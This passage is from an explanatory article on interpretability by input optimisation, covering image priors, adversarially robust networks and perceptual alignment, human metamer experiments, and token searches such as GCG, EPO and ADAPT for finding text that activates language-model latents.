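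Keeping the prior fixed and changing the network also helps. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) ran activation maximisation on vision transformers and on a copy with random weights, to check that the patterns came from what the networks had learned. Anything that appears in the random copy's pictures must come from the method or the architecture.

Different units in one network should also give different pictures. Görgün and colleagues plotted the ResNet50 activations of visualisations for five dog breeds, along with those of real photographs. The photographs formed five separate groups, but the Fourier visualisations all fell at a single point away from them. Those visualisations evidently reveal little about how the network tells the breeds apart.

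The choice of unit can matter as much as the prior. When Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO on individual units of a vision transformer, the network's top prediction for the resulting images was correct only 11% of the time. When they used the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, with the same prior, the figure was 99%. In ResNet-50, however, switching from units to latents lowered the figure from 92% to 83%.

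Finally, researchers can test the description a picture suggests on images that weren't used to make the picture, as Olah and colleagues did with fur. Such tests matter because researchers' taste also acts as a prior. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a web page with the same title as Olah and colleagues' article, notes that researchers adjust their objectives and settings by judging the pictures, and that they don't customarily fix the procedure in advance. If they keep adjusting until a unit's picture looks like a dog, the resemblance may come as much from the adjustments as from the unit. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing the settings on one set of units and applying them unchanged to others.

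## Why are the results more readable on robustly trained networks?

Image priors make pictures readable by restricting the search. Adversarial training instead changes the network, by training it on inputs perturbed to make it fail. Plain gradient ascent on a network robustly trained in this way often produces recognisable objects without a prior. Researchers disagree about why. The pictures also reflect what this particular network has learned, and it is usually less accurate than an ordinary network and relies on different features.

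### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The program alternates between the two parts of this formula. It first holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation $\delta$ for each image in a batch. Then it holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) used seven PGD steps of length 0.5 and an L2 budget of 3.0. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget allows a typical change of about two brightness levels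 per input value. With seven extra gradient calculations, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect on a classifier's sensitivities with an artificial task. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one input equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose another 10,000 faint inputs each have an average of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single faint input is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the faint inputs. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.08 can move the faint inputs' average from 0.04 to −0.04 times the label, which makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

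Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this task gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is the accuracy the one reliable input can provide by itself. A linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights, so a picture of the gradient would show 10,000 faint values after ordinary training and one strong value after adversarial training.

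### What becomes readable

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradient of the loss for image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The robust networks were trained with L2 budgets of 1.5, 0.314 and 1, respectively. The gradients were clipped at extreme values and rescaled, with no other processing. They looked like noise for the ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the objects for the robust ones. Tsipras and colleagues called these gradient experiments "only exploratory". They also ran PGD with budgets much larger than the ones used in training. The altered images often looked like members of another class when made with the robust networks, but like noisy versions of the original when made with the ordinary ones.

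Engstrom and colleagues then applied activation maximisation and representation inversion to the layer just before the logits in ResNet-50 networks. To visualise a unit, they started from noise or a random photograph and took 200 gradient steps to raise the unit's activation, without a penalty, random shifts or an image generator. In the robust network, different starting images led to the same pattern. They labelled one unit "long fish" and another "insect legs", and the test images that activated these units most strongly contained matching shapes. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the same procedure gave abstract patterns or images that still resembled the starting point.

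Inversion starts from one photograph and changes it to match the activations of a second, the target. On the ordinary network, the activations could match almost exactly while the image still looked like the starting photograph. On the robust network, the image came to resemble the target, whatever the starting photograph. This also worked for photographs from classes outside the training set and for random kaleidoscope patterns.

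Engstrom and colleagues supported these pictures with a measurement that doesn't rely on human judgement. They limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph and recorded how closely it could match the target's activations. The search found a close match after a short move on the ordinary network, but on the robust network it couldn't get close until the limit was far larger than the training budget of 3.0. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside the small region around each training image that PGD had explored.

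### Explanations for readable gradients

Researchers call input gradients "perceptually aligned" when people can relate them to the image. Tsipras, Engstrom and their colleagues attribute this alignment to the choice of perturbations. People ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too should rely on features that people use. This can only be part of the explanation, because a network that gives every image the same answer also ignores small changes. The training labels must determine what the network still responds to.

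Tsipras and colleagues also suggested a connection with generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained in competition with a second network that tries to detect fakes. Robust training and GAN training both involve minimising over one set of variables and maximising over another, and they conjectured that this shared form leads to realistic images.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. They treat this part as a smooth surface called the data manifold. A small change along the surface turns a photograph into another plausible photograph, while a change at right angles to it adds something that photographs don't contain. They call a network off-manifold robust if changes away from the surface affect its output much less than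 changes in general.

For small random changes, this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface. If $g$ is the input gradient, a small change $u$ alters the output by about $g \cdot u$. Let $u$ be random noise of equal strength in all directions, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$ be the parts of $u$ and $g$ that point away from the surface. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

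The function from the first section, $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$, is a simple example. Suppose $x_2$ is zero in all real data, so the data manifold is the line $x_2 = 0$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$, and the ratio is $1/5$. The weight of −1 on $x_2$ has no effect on any real input, so nothing in ordinary training corrects it. If we add a penalty on the length of the gradient, training can remove that weight without adding any mistakes on real data, and the gradient becomes $(2, 0)$. Reducing the weight on $x_1$ would also lower the penalty, but at some point it would make the classifier worse. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training works in the same way, removing sensitivity first where it isn't needed to classify the data, but they say they don't have a rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

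They add that a readable gradient should highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the label, which they call the signal. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is a distractor. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class, contains no distractor.

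### Evidence that separates the explanations

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, a penalty on the length of the gradient, and randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input. They applied these methods at many strengths. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To measure readability, they compared each network's input gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. They made this comparison with LPIPS, an existing measure of how similar two images look to people.

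With little robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes away from the manifold than to changes along it. As the training got stronger, sensitivity to changes away from the manifold fell, sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's. Networks trained on small ImageNet pictures also lost accuracy and similarity when the training was too strong.

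This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that more robustness always makes a network more readable. The GAN conjecture also looks doubtful as a general explanation, because the gradient penalty and randomised smoothing both gave aligned gradients without an opponent. The off-manifold account predicts both results. However, the measure of readability can't show whether a gradient contains only the signal. A diffusion model represents the whole image, including the background, so a network that had learned to model whole images would also score well.

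Srinivas and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the letter "A" to MNIST digit images as a distractor, then applying noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports the claim about signal, although a fixed letter next to a digit is far simpler than the background of a photograph.

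Other explanations remain possible, including Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that robust networks have less superposition. The causation may also run both ways. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and others in which training a network to have readable gradients made it more robust.

None of these experiments involved asking people what they could see. An early attempt at measurement, *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018), scored gradients by how accurately a classifier could label them, but a classifier may recognise patterns that people can't. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warned that claims about robust networks' alignment with human vision rested mostly on visualisations.

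### Metamers tested on people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at some layer of the network, though it may look or sound quite different. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should still recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the original.

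Making a metamer is a form of representation inversion. Feather and colleagues started each search from noise and ran it for 24,000 steps without a prior. To guard against failed searches, they kept a result only if the network gave it the same label as the original image and if, on each of three measures, its activations matched the original's more closely than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other.

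Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". The images came from 400 photographs, and no participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Across 12 experiments, 270 people recruited online passed the attention checks, or about 20 per experiment. Participants recognised metamers from ten ordinary networks less often at later layers, and their accuracy at the last layers was close to chance, about 6%. The networks still classified these metamers correctly.

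Metamers from each of five adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search on an ordinary AlexNet, an older convolutional network. This made its metamers more recognisable, but less so than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. The benefit of adversarial training therefore goes beyond the smoothness that such a penalty adds.

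As a control, they trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, but this did not bring the same benefit. Srinivas and colleagues did succeed with random noise, probably because their noise was much stronger. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, training on random perturbations as small as the control's would barely constrain the network, so the control doesn't rule out a benefit from stronger noise.

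A network's robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet provide clearer evidence. One blurs its activations before reducing their resolution, which avoids uneven sampling that can create fine stripes in optimised images. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised the first network's metamers significantly more often, mainly those from intermediate layers.

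Feather and colleagues explain why a robust network can still produce metamers that people don't recognise. Its responses are largely unaffected by changes that people ignore, but they may also be unaffected by changes that people notice, and those changes make a metamer unrecognisable. Many of these extra invariances seem to be specific to one network. Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50, but they did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of different vision networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. Adversarial training apparently removes some of the invariances specific to each network.

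The results also held for networks that recognise spoken words. In six further experiments with 120 participants, who had 793 words to choose from, adversarial training generally made the metamers easier to recognise. The improvement was larger when the training perturbed a simulation of the inner ear's output than when it perturbed the sound wave.

A recognisable metamer doesn't prove that a network processes images as people do. As Feather and colleagues point out, a model that simply copied its input would pass the recognition test perfectly.

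### Perturbations that change people's answers

Metamers test whether people ignore the same image changes as a network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead tested whether people respond to the changes that affect a robust network. They used PGD-style searches on ResNet50 networks to alter photographs of animals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "fish" or "insect".

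Perturbations with an L2 budget of 30, made using a network trained at a budget of 3, changed the category that people reported in about 90% of cases. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations were optimised towards a chosen category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same budget, did not raise the rate. The results were largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

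People change their answers on these images too, so the images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. A budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each input value by about 20 brightness levels. To disrupt people's answers as much as a robust network's, the perturbation had to be about twice as large. The method also worked when the starting image was not a photograph of one of the nine kinds of animal. With arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, people reported the target 55% of the time.

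I find this the most convincing evidence that the readability is real, because it measures what people report and includes ordinary networks as a comparison. But the participants had to choose one of nine animals, so someone who saw a dog with a few fish-like features might have answered "fish" without seeing a convincing fish. The experiment also tested only whole categories, not whether people could correctly describe a hidden unit's role from its picture.

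Gaziv and colleagues also compared networks trained at three budgets. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Perturbations from the network trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less, relative to their size, than those from the network trained at 3. This fits the idea that a moderate amount of robust training works best, though three budgets are too few to locate the best one.

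### A picture of a different network

Engstrom and colleagues say that their visualisations depend entirely on the network, with no added bias from a prior. That is correct for the robust network, but they also describe adversarial training as a way of imposing a prior on what a network learns. The human preference for certain features is therefore still present, but it is now built into the weights during training instead of being added to the search for an image.

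A researcher who wants to understand an ordinary network already in use could train a robust copy of it and get clear pictures, but these would show what the copy had learned. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary networks, so the pictures would tend to leave out the features a person would be least likely to guess.

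The drop in accuracy confirms that the two networks don't use the same information. These are Engstrom and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50:

| Images | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.13% | 0.13% |
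| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network made nearly four times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the standard one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on an artificial task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, however much data it learns from. This suggests that better training methods can't always prevent the loss of accuracy. They also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when training images are scarce, particularly on MNIST.

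The mismatch disappears if the robust network is the one people will use. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, trained very robust networks so that adversarial examples could explain the networks' answers. They altered an image towards "tabby cat" and concluded from the result that the network had rejected that answer because the cat's stripes and whiskers had too little contrast. Grad-CAM, a common method that produces a heatmap of important regions, could only have highlighted an area of the photograph. But their robust CIFAR-10 network classified only 68.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.9% for a less robust network that also had adversarial training.

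### Readable directions from ordinary networks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, try to avoid this choice by keeping the ordinary network and changing the backward calculation. Backpropagation normally passes the signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input was positive. They replace this switch with a gradual one. If the gate follows a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, for example, an input of −0.3 lets 31% of the signal through and an input of 0.3 lets 69% through. They make a similar change to max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values. The network's scores stay the same because the forward calculation doesn't change.

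They call the resulting direction a soft pullback. In transformers, the method also treats quantities such as attention weights as constants, whereas an ordinary gradient accounts for how the input changes them. To alter an image, they follow the pullback for a few steps, recomputing it after each one. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that had contained no ostrich. Gradient ascent with the same settings mostly produced noise.

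The numerical tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three ordinary networks: ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and compared the two versions on five measures, for a total of 60 comparisons across the three networks. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. The clearest gains were on infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in a score when the image changes. Replacing gradient ascent with pullback ascent cut infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5, depending on the network.

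These measures test whether the explanations fit the network's behaviour, not whether people can read them. For readability, Satkiewicz and colleagues rely on example pictures, which are weaker evidence than Feather's or Gaziv's. Pullback ascent also did worse than gradient ascent on Random Logit, which compares the explanation for one class with the explanation for another. On ResNet50, gradient ascent scored 0.002 and pullback ascent scored 0.212, where lower is better. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that different classes share visual features. Alternatively, the softened rules may bring out similar structure whatever the target. Applying the same rules to a network with random weights would help show how much of the structure the rules create by themselves.

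Ordinary networks seem to contain readable directions, but these are not their input gradients. A soft pullback resembles an average over nearby inputs and suppresses some of the network's sensitivity to small changes. That sensitivity is real, and an attacker can exploit it. Someone looking for the smallest change that alters the network's answer would still need the noisy gradient.

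## How are inputs optimised when they are text?

A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list, so a search can't adjust text by tiny amounts as it can adjust a pixel. Researchers have built searches that swap, add or rewrite whole tokens, often using gradients to choose which changes to try. These searches can find text that activates a chosen latent more strongly than anything in a large corpus, but two runs on the same latent may give very different results.

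### Why gradient ascent fails on tokens

OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each model uses a table to convert every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers to raise a latent's activation. But only 50,257 points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, so gradient ascent will almost always end at a point that doesn't.

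Rounding the result to the nearest token can lose all the gains from the search. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with tokens at 0, 1 and 4. A latent's activation peaks at 10 when the embedding is 2.2, but is 0 for the tokens at 0 and 1, and 3 for the token at 4. Gradient ascent finds the peak, but rounding then gives the token at 1, where the activation is 0, even though the token at 4 has a higher activation.

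*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that earlier work on BERT, an older Google language model, ran into this problem. Using a weighted mixture of tokens instead of choosing a single token did not succeed on BERT either, though it had moderate success on smaller models.

Trying every prompt is impossible. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens, and 603,072 ways to replace a single token in any one of them.

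### Staying close to real tokens

One remedy is to keep adjusting embeddings but hold them close to real tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, did this with regularisation and explicit constraints. They optimised for the model's output rather than an internal latent, searching for prompts that made a chosen continuation as probable as possible. They compared the results to images of goldfish and tarantulas that researchers had optimised using image classifiers.

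Their method relies on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. To check this, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. Many of the clusters made sense, but the tokens nearest the centres were often strange strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and the same few kept turning up. The famous discovery of anomalous tokens came from this check rather than from the prompt search itself.

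When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and tried the few thousand it failed to repeat on ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed on 374 of them. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", mostly fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so led to stalling, evasions, insults or unrelated words.

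The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), measured the effect on three older models by showing each model three examples of a repeated string and then a new string to repeat. GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 randomly chosen English words. The largest GPT-2 repeated 43 of the tokens and 98 of the words. The anomalous tokens were among the closest to the centre of all the embeddings in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but among the furthest from it in the largest GPT-2. A token's distance from the centre is therefore not a reliable sign that it is anomalous.

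Readers' comments on the original post supplied much of the explanation. These strings were common in the text used to choose the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the models, so the models had almost no opportunity to learn how to handle them. Several are the usernames of people who had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments on a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. According to one comment, later models mostly lack the problem.

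Input optimisation that searches the whole vocabulary could select a valid token that the model never learned to handle. A strong activation from such a token would be little evidence of how the latent responds to ordinary text.

### Ranking swaps with a gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack chatbots' safety training, uses real tokens throughout. It changes one token at a time and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test.

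The lookup in the embedding table can be written as a multiplication. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the table gives the chosen token's embedding, and unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the activation $f$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$, swapping token $a$ for token $b$ there changes the activation by roughly

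$$\Delta f \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g_i$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two embeddings. The gradient for entry $b$ of the one-hot vector is $E_b \cdot g_i$. Since $E_a \cdot g_i$ is the same for every replacement at that position, sorting tokens by their one-hot gradients also sorts them by their estimated effect. A single backward pass gives an estimate for every token at every position.

GCG takes the several hundred best-ranked tokens for each position, randomly draws a batch of swaps from them, and runs the model on each altered prompt to measure the real activation. It keeps the best prompt and repeats the process.

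The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant, but swapping a token changes the embedding a lot, so the estimate can be wrong. For example, suppose the activation is $2\max(x_1, 0) - x_2$, as in the first section, and the current token's embedding is $(0.2, -0.5)$, where the activation is 0.9 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$. For a token at $(1, 0.5)$, the estimated gain is 0.6, which is exactly right. For a token at $(-1, -3)$, the estimated gain is only 0.1, so GCG would rank it lower, but the real gain is 2.1 because the gradient changes where $x_1$ reaches zero.

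### Growing a prompt from the model's predictions

Beam search needs no gradient. It starts from several short prompts, tries many different tokens at the end of each, and keeps the prompts that produce the highest activation. The tokens it tries come from the model's next-token predictions. One run of the model gives both the activation and the next predictions, so each step takes little computation. BEAST, which also began as an attack, uses beam search in this way.

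However, a plain beam search can't revise tokens it has already added. Suppose a latent responds to the word "foo" and the program measures its activation at the last token of the prompt. Adding another "foo" keeps the activation high at each step, so the search may end with a row of them. A prompt with a single "foo" at the end and different words before it might have produced a higher activation.

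### Trading activation against fluency

A GCG search that only maximises an activation usually ends in a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and different scripts. Thompson and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, since fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible prompts and nothing in the objective favours it. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds a penalty on improbable text:

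$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, $f(t)$ is the activation, and $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction of the next token after the first $i$ tokens. $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The average of $H$ over the prompt is the prompt's cross-entropy. A value of 4.6 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 100, and lower values mean more predictable text. The objective has the same form as the one for images, with a language model as the prior.

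Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model, and used the same model's cross-entropy to measure fluency. Passages of 12 tokens from its training data have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The researchers treated any text below 6 as reasonably natural.

One unit in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples. The table gives four prompts that EPO found for it, with their scores at two values of $\lambda$.

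| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
| Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 | 6.63 | −0.59 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

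With $\lambda = 0.1$ the "Longlowball" prompt wins because it activates the unit most. With $\lambda = 1$ the fluent prompt about frequencies wins. The preference changes at $\lambda \approx 0.66$, a value nobody could have known before the search. The best setting differs from unit to unit, so EPO runs many settings at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
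2. For each prompt, compute the one-hot gradients of the objective and list the 512 best-ranked tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for another from these lists.
4. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest score. The same variant may win at several values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one of the prompts, to help the search escape from dead ends.

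A run tests about 77,000 prompts and takes roughly 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It produces a range of prompts, from fluent ones with modest activations to garbled ones with strong activations, and the researcher then chooses among them.

The prompts showed that the unit in layer 10 responds to "for example", "i.e." and "eg", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". It also responds strongly to hybrids such as "example f.ie.", which might be very hard to find in any corpus. Thompson and colleagues interpret the hybrids as a sign that the unit detects several phrases whose effects add up. But this description holds only for activations above about 5. Below that, the unit responds to many unrelated things.

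A unit in layer 3 was harder to interpret. Even its strongest prompts mixed words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", with list numbers and the word "depending". EPO's prompts activated the unit more strongly than the dataset examples did, but they didn't make its role clearer.

EPO can also target an output. Thompson and colleagues used it to search for prompts that made "dog" the most probable next token. They banned prompts that contained the word, because otherwise the search often repeated it. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a cross-entropy of about 4.5. A less fluent prompt, beginning with "canine not running", raised the logit for "dog" further above the next-highest logit.

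### Combining the methods

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compared these methods on sparse autoencoder latents and combined parts of them into a new method. It found that GCG did better in the early layers and beam search did slightly better in the last ones, and that each often succeeded where the other failed.

ADAPT begins with a beam search that can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It then improves the resulting prompts for 25 rounds. Each round uses one of two methods, with equal probability: gradient-ranked token swaps, as in GCG, or replacing tokens with ones the language model predicts for those positions.

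ADAPT is also designed to stop one early success from taking over the search. It divides the prompts into three groups that descend from separate beam searches and reserves two places for the best prompts in each group. Prompts from all the groups compete for the remaining places, but no group can take more than twice its share. A fluency penalty starts near zero and increases during the run, so it hardly constrains the early search.

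The test used 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 81 from each of six layers. Cardoso and colleagues chose latents that vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. They measured success with the activation ratio, which is the latent's activation on the optimised prompt divided by its activation on the strongest dataset example on record. If the latent reaches 40 on the strongest example and 50 on the prompt, the ratio is 1.25.

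In all six layers, ADAPT's average ratio was at least as high as every other method's. The next table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

| | ADAPT | EPO | Beam search | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 78.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| EPO | 21.4% | – | 49.8% | 36.8% |
| Beam search | 12.8% | 50.2% | – | 43.6% |
| GCG | 29.6% | 63.2% | 56.4% | – |

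Beating GCG's token swapping on 70.4% of latents is a solid improvement, although GCG still found the better prompt for about three in ten. The comparison is between complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the beam search, the predicted tokens or the separate groups.

EPO did poorly partly because of the set-up. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts and counted the best one, but with EPO they spent the same effort on six versions of the trade-off between activation and fluency. They point out that EPO's prompts tend to become minor variations on one another. They also ran EPO for 50 rounds, while Thompson and colleagues used 300.

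### Noisy gradients and diverging runs

Cardoso and colleagues then tested GCG's assumption that the gradient identifies good token swaps. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and generated 128 variants of each. Half the variants took their new token from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, and half from the language model's own predictions. They recorded which variants raised the activation and the new token's gradient rank.

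A token near the top of the gradient's ranking was hardly more likely to improve the input than one near the bottom, although the largest improvements tended to come from the top. The model's own predictions led to many improvements that the gradient had ranked in the middle or near the bottom. Most of the useful tokens at the very bottom were punctuation and formatting.

The gradient is still useful as a coarse filter. The first comparison, which found the even spread, covered only tokens already in the top 1,024. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones included more improvements. But a search that relies on the gradient alone will miss many good swaps.

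GCG's results also vary between runs because each run draws its swaps at random. On 50 latents chosen to include many difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues started three runs from a prompt written by a language model and three from a prompt of random tokens. The typical gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the strongest dataset activation. If that activation were 40, one run might end at 30 and another at 38. The model-written prompt did better in 62% of the comparisons, but the experiment used only one prompt of each kind, so we can't conclude that fluent starting points are better in general.

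Thompson and colleagues saw an even wider spread with EPO. They ran it 60 times on the unit that responds to examples, each time from different random prompts, and the highest activation at the end of a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Erhan and colleagues' image searches had mostly agreed with one another. The unit responds mainly to example phrases only at activations above 5, so someone who had seen only the worst run would have missed the pattern. A single failed run on text is therefore very weak evidence that a latent has no strong trigger.

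### Does fluency make a prompt readable?

Fluency might keep the search out of dead ends or make the result easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested the first idea by adding fluency penalties of four strengths to GCG on the difficult latents. Stronger penalties led to lower activations, so they hindered the search.

For the second, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 latents: the 50 difficult ones and ten for which a search had beaten the best dataset example. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the authors, the strongest dataset examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where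 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GCG's prompts tended to be easier to read the more strongly they activated the latent (correlation 0.645), even though its objective had no fluency penalty. Nearly all the prompts that activated the latent more strongly than the best dataset example were readable, but activation and readability were less closely related among weaker prompts. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG didn't noticeably improve its readability ratings. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than either version of GCG.

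These results suggest that a strongly activating prompt can be useful without being fluent. If a latent responds to one word or topic, a single word in the prompt can show what the latent detects, whatever surrounds it. However, the raters only had to judge whether a prompt fitted a given explanation of the latent, which is easier than working out the explanation from the prompt.

The evidence about the penalty is also limited, because raters saw only $\lambda = 1$, and the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. At $\lambda = 1$, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 10 to 5 counts as much as raising the activation by 5. That is half the peak activation for a latent that peaks at 10, but only a twentieth for one that peaks at 100. Peaks are typically much higher in later layers, where most of the rated latents came from, so the penalty may have been too weak to make much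 difference. ADAPT also encourages fluency itself, through a late penalty of its own and by taking many of its tokens from the language model's predictions, which already favour natural text.

The kind of unit probably matters as well. Cardoso and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder latents, which are each meant to respond to one specific pattern. Thompson and colleagues argued for fluency using individual neurons, and their layer 3 neuron shows that a strong activation can be hard to interpret. They also wanted to explore prompts just outside the range of ordinary text, and a garbled prompt doesn't serve that purpose even if it produces a higher activation.

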